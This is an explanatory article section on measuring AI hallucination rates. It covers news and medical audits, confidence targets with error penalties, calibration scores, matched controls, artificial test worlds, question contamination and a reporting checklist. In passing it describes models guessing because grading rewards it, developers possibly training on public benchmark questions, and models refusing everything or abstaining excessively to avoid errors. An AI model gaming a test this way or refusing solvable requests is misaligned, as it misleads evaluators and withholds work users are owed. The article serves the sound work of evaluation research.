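For news, the natural comparison is with a search engine. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, describes a test with 30 questions based on propaganda, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The six chatbots tested were more likely than the four search engines to challenge the false claims. So an assistant can make many errors and still be better than a search engine for some purposes.

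### The same model in an audit and a test

In the news study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and 20% of its answers contained significant factual inaccuracies, not counting errors in quotes. In a pilot study by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, GPT-4o wrote 500-word summaries of 50 medical notes. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 21 of the summaries, or 42%, contained incorrect information, even though the model had the notes in its prompt and didn't need to find or remember any facts.

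The whole gap could come from how serious an error had to be to count. ChatGPT's 20% in the news study covers only inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader, while the 42% for medical summaries seems to cover any incorrect information. Including minor inaccuracies raises ChatGPT's rate in the news study to 51%, above the 42%. The 42% also has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way because it is based on only 50 summaries.

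The tasks differ in ways that could push the rates in opposite directions. A long summary of a detailed medical note gives a model many chances to make an error, whereas some of the news questions need only a name or a number. But ChatGPT had to find current sources for the news questions, and could fail by relying on an old article. The two figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4o is more accurate about news or medicine, or whether web search helped. Researchers could test the effect of web search by putting the broadcasters' 30 questions to the same model with and without it, and having the same journalists grade both sets of answers without knowing which set used search.

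## Benchmark designs that address these dependencies

Benchmark designers can't remove every influence on a hallucination rate, but they can hold some fixed and report the rest. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this and tested some of them, with mixed results.

### Confidence targets

Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing, and a hidden penalty for errors leaves each model to decide how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose to state a confidence target, t, in the question itself. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is:

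p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, answering beats abstaining exactly when p is above t.

For a target of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure can expect −0.2. The 2025 paper mistakenly prints a penalty of 2 for this target. That penalty corresponds to a target of two thirds, and under it the model that is 70% sure would gain by answering, against its instructions. A target of 0.5 gives the one-point penalty of AA-Omniscience's net score, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

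In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues call such tests "open rubric" evaluations and also express the rule as partial credit for abstaining. If a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, the break-even confidence is again 75%. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar rules that candidates knew in advance.

Evaluators could ask the same questions with several confidence targets and check whether the model abstains more often as the target rises. The model doesn't have to state a probability, so users don't see answers such as "I'm 1/365 certain" about a birthday.

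### Whether models follow stated penalties

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 leading models on school mathematics, medical exam questions and graduate-level science. They told the models the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 1 to 100 points. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

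Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also found almost no change in how often models abstained. Telling the models to base that choice on their own confidence made little difference. The researchers then applied the optimal rule themselves by discarding answers whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of at least 10, this raised the average score of all ten models in their main table. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004.

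Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't use it. However, all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by abstaining on every question. The stated confidence was therefore of some use, but too high to be a good guide on such hard questions.

Kalai and colleagues found a clearer response in other experiments, in which they told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit an abstention would earn on SimpleQA. The models abstained more as the credit rose, but at credits equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four would still have scored higher by never answering.

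Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test. They told GPT-4o to choose an answer, rate its confidence, and abstain if the rating was below a given threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions and more accurate answers, but GPT-4o abstained more than it should have. With a threshold of 46%, it abstained about half the time on questions where its confidence, estimated from the probabilities it gave the options, was 80%. The same instructions produced few abstentions in Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers reworded them. Benchmark results can therefore still depend on wording even when the instructions state a threshold.

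The kind of question may explain why the results differ. Both experiments that found a clear response used SimpleQA, which tests recall, while the others mostly used problems that a model can reason through. A model may be less likely to withhold an answer it has just worked out. Giving the same models both kinds of question with identical instructions would test this.

Training can make models cautious, which instructions often fail to do. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with different penalties for errors. The abstention rate for a penalty of 1 and the share correct for a penalty of 10 are each calculated from the other two figures for that penalty.

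| Penalty during training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% |
| 10 | About 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced the share of correct answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced it by about 26 points. In similar runs on logic puzzles with an even smaller model, a penalty of 20 made the model abstain on every puzzle.

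These runs are close to a controlled experiment, which the theory of guessing had lacked, because the models differed in little besides the penalty. They are good evidence that rewarding a small model without penalizing errors trains it to guess. They don't test whether leaderboards lead developers to choose such rewards.

The benefits of training a system to abstain may not carry over to new questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate "selector" to decide whether to release each answer from Qwen3-14B. On TriviaQA, the selector released 30.9% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on the original model's confidence released 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. On Google search questions, which the selector had not been trained on, it scored worse than a system that always abstains. Training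 the answering model itself brought no consistent improvement.

A confidence target also can't help much if a model badly misjudges its chances. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3%. With a target just under 50%, it would have attempted them all and scored about −0.79 per conjecture. The gap would probably be smaller for conjectures someone else picked, because a model that selects problems by its own estimates tends to select those it overestimates.

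### Scoring confidence directly

A benchmark can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct and score that probability. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) does this with 200 private multiple-choice questions in English. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than if it had always said 50%. Two models scored better than the human who took the test.

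Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want leaderboards to add a column for calibration scores. They looked at public reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them, although OpenAI's report on GPT-4 had included some. Their proposal requires only a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct, which most short-answer tests can provide. For long answers, researchers haven't agreed on what the confidence score should refer to.

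### Adoption and the choice of threshold

Leading benchmarks don't seem to have adopted confidence targets. Artificial Analysis lists dozens of evaluations, and none of its short descriptions mentions such a target. Its version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey now gives no credit to work with a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. This encourages models to leave out doubtful claims, but a model gains nothing by declining a task it is likely to get wrong.

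One objection to confidence targets is that any threshold is arbitrary. A penalty of 3 points for a wrong answer may be too low for a hospital and too high for someone brainstorming. Kalai and colleagues reply that graders can apply even a random threshold objectively if the instructions state it, and that a single model could then be the best at every threshold.

Model rankings will depend on a benchmark's threshold for now, because current models respond too weakly to the penalty stated in the prompt. On logic puzzles, the model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per question when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when each error lost 20 points. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. A single model trained to follow whatever penalty the prompt stated adjusted only slightly and didn't match the models trained for one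 setting. A benchmark should therefore report results at several thresholds and publish the raw counts, so that readers can apply a penalty that suits their own use.

### Matched controls

A model that refuses everything never hallucinates, so a test of only impossible requests would give it a perfect score. Matched controls prevent this by pairing each impossible request with a similar one that the model can fulfil. Evaluators can then take the share of impossible requests that the model refuses and subtract the share of solvable requests that it refuses. The result is zero for a model that refuses everything or nothing. Dasu and colleagues' programming study included 91 solvable requests for this reason.

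The controls have to be hard to tell apart from the impossible requests. If the invented software packages sound obscure and the real ones are famous, a model can do well by refusing anything unfamiliar. A real package with very few users is a fairer control for an invented one.

If all the questions have answers, a benchmark can use the model's own guesses as the control. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model abstain and then made it guess, which shows whether it was right to abstain. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure facts. The last column is the sum of the two before it minus 1, so it is zero if the model abstains as often on questions it would get right as on questions it would get wrong.

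| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Errors withheld | Correct answers kept | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% | 0.04 |
| Told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% | 0.35 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% | 0.48 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% | 0.44 |

GPT-5 mini got the smallest share of its answers wrong when told to say "I don't know" if unsure, but it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. The same instruction made Llama 3 8B answer only 0.2% of the questions.

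I-CALM is a prompt that asks the model to rate its confidence, lists principles such as telling the truth, and states a scoring rule of 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining. Under this rule, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the model's chance of being correct is above 70%. Averaged over three models, I-CALM was 28.7% more selective than the best alternative that answered equally many questions, but GPT-5 mini was an exception. Zong and colleagues found that the stated reward for abstaining had the largest effect of the prompt's three components.

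A forced guess is an imperfect control because a model that has just abstained may guess less accurately than it could. This would make some unnecessary abstentions look justified.

### Artificial worlds

*HalluWorld* needs neither human annotators nor model judges, because it asks about worlds whose complete state is available to a program. Its 1,718 questions cover three settings. In the grid worlds, a model reads what an agent saw as it moved through rooms and must then say, for example, how many objects a room contains or which tiles a flood will cover. The chess positions come from real puzzles followed by 14 random legal moves, so that memorised games are little help. The third setting uses logs of software tasks in a Linux terminal, where the state of the files determines the answer.

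Because the designers control everything in the grid worlds, they can change one feature at a time. GPT-5.4-mini hallucinated on 15.4% of questions when it received the worlds as lists of objects and on 29.0% when it received them as maps drawn with text characters. Extra text can also lead to more errors, even when it is correct. In one setting, adding a notice board with accurate rules raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 28.4% to 42.0%.

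However, a model's behavior in artificial worlds may not predict its behavior in real use. Comparing the three parts of *HalluWorld* gives some idea of the problem, since the terminal logs are much more realistic than the grid worlds. The table gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rates.

| What the question tests | Grid worlds | Terminal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading visible information | 0.4% | 0.9% |
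| Remembering earlier observations | 5.9% | 2.8% |
| Cause and effect | 25.3% | 0.9% |
| Recognising insufficient evidence | 0.1% | 23.1% |

GPT-5.5 recognised insufficient evidence almost every time in grid worlds, but failed to do so almost a quarter of the time with the terminal logs. Testing it only in grid worlds would not have predicted this failure rate. The logs' greater realism may not be the only reason for the difference, because another model wrote the terminal questions and the designers kept only those that model had rated difficult.

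The models' rankings carried over better than their rates did. For the 12 models in both parts, the rank correlation between overall rates is 0.87, although Kimi K2.6 fell from seventh to last. Some of this agreement may come from the set-up, because in both parts the reasoning models had about 16,000 tokens for thinking and the others had only 256 tokens in total. Artificial worlds are therefore more useful for finding out what causes hallucinations than for estimating how often a product will produce them.

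### New versions and private questions

Benchmarks need updating as models improve, and an update can change scores even when the models stay the same. For version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for models, which lowered most models' net scores.

Updating a benchmark's questions can change one measure and leave another unchanged. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains on 20. Its net score is 40. If the update removes 20 of the questions it answered correctly, it has 40 right and 20 wrong answers out of 80, so its net score falls to 25, but the share of its non-correct responses that are errors stays at 50%.

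Removing easy questions from AA-Omniscience can't readily explain every change in its results. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% to 4% and its net score rose from 42 to 46, so the model's settings or something else may have changed too. Scoring the same answers on both sets of questions would isolate the effect of changing the questions.

Public questions let outsiders check a benchmark, but developers may train on them, deliberately or not. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public ones. This difference is better evidence of whether exposure to the public questions raised scores than the correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets, which would be just as high if every model had gained ten points from seeing the public questions.

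One model could still have trained on the public questions without its score standing out. With only a few hundred public questions, chance alone typically moves a net score by three or four points, which could hide a small gain. The comparison dates from the launch of version 1.1 in October 2026, so Artificial Analysis would have to repeat it to cover newer models.

### Comparing languages

A benchmark could combine the advantages of translated and native questions by having native speakers write questions in each language and translating every question into all the others. If a model then does worse in Bengali than in Danish on the same questions, the facts being tested can't explain the difference. If it does worse on questions about Bangladesh in both languages, it probably lacks knowledge about Bangladesh. Translation quickly becomes expensive, because ten languages with 200 questions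 each would require 18,000 translations.

The judge needs a separate check in each language, using real model answers. If it passes about 95% of sound answers, 200 labelled sound answers are enough to estimate that rate to within about three percentage points. That is precise enough to interpret a 20-point gap between two languages but not a 2-point gap.

For long answers, the simplest way to equalise length is to ask for the same number of facts in every language. The model should be free to abstain on individual facts, because the quota could otherwise lead it to invent more in the languages it knows least well. Benchmarks should also test confidence targets in each language, because the same instruction to be 75% sure may affect a model differently in Danish than in Bengali.

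### A reporting checklist

A hallucination rate is much easier to interpret if its authors report the choices behind it. The table does this for an invented result.

| Item | Hypothetical result |
|---|---|
| Definition | Factuality error: the answer conflicts with the facts as of 1 October 2026 |
| Task | 1,000 short questions about Danish public life, version 2 of the test, no documents or web search |
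| Wording variants | Stated confidence target of 75%; three versions of the instructions, with 16%, 18% and 21% of questions answered wrongly |
| Language | Danish questions by native speakers, with instructions and answers in Danish |
| Counts (18% version) | 520 correct, 180 wrong, 300 abstentions |
| Unit | Whole answers with one fact each; 180 errors are 18% of questions and 25.7% of answers given |
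| Judge error | Language model with reference answers; on 400 other answers labelled by Danish speakers, it caught 95% of the wrong ones and passed 96% of the correct ones |
| Uncertainty interval | 23.9% of answers wrong after correction for judge error; 95% interval 20% to 28% |

For longer answers, the entry for the unit should also explain how the judge treats hedged statements. Liu and colleagues argue that "X is likely true" is a different claim from "X is true".

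The interval in the table accounts for random variation in both the 700 answers and the 400 labels. For a test with several claims per conversation, the calculation would have to treat each conversation as one unit.

With a target of 75%, each error subtracts 3 points, so the raw counts give a total of 520 − 3 × 180 = −20, which is worse than the zero a model would score by never answering. Correcting for the judge's mistakes leaves about 167 of the 700 answers wrong and raises the total to 533 − 3 × 167 = 32. The total would be zero if exactly 25% of the answers were wrong. Since the interval includes 25%, the test is too small to determine whether the model should have answered at all.
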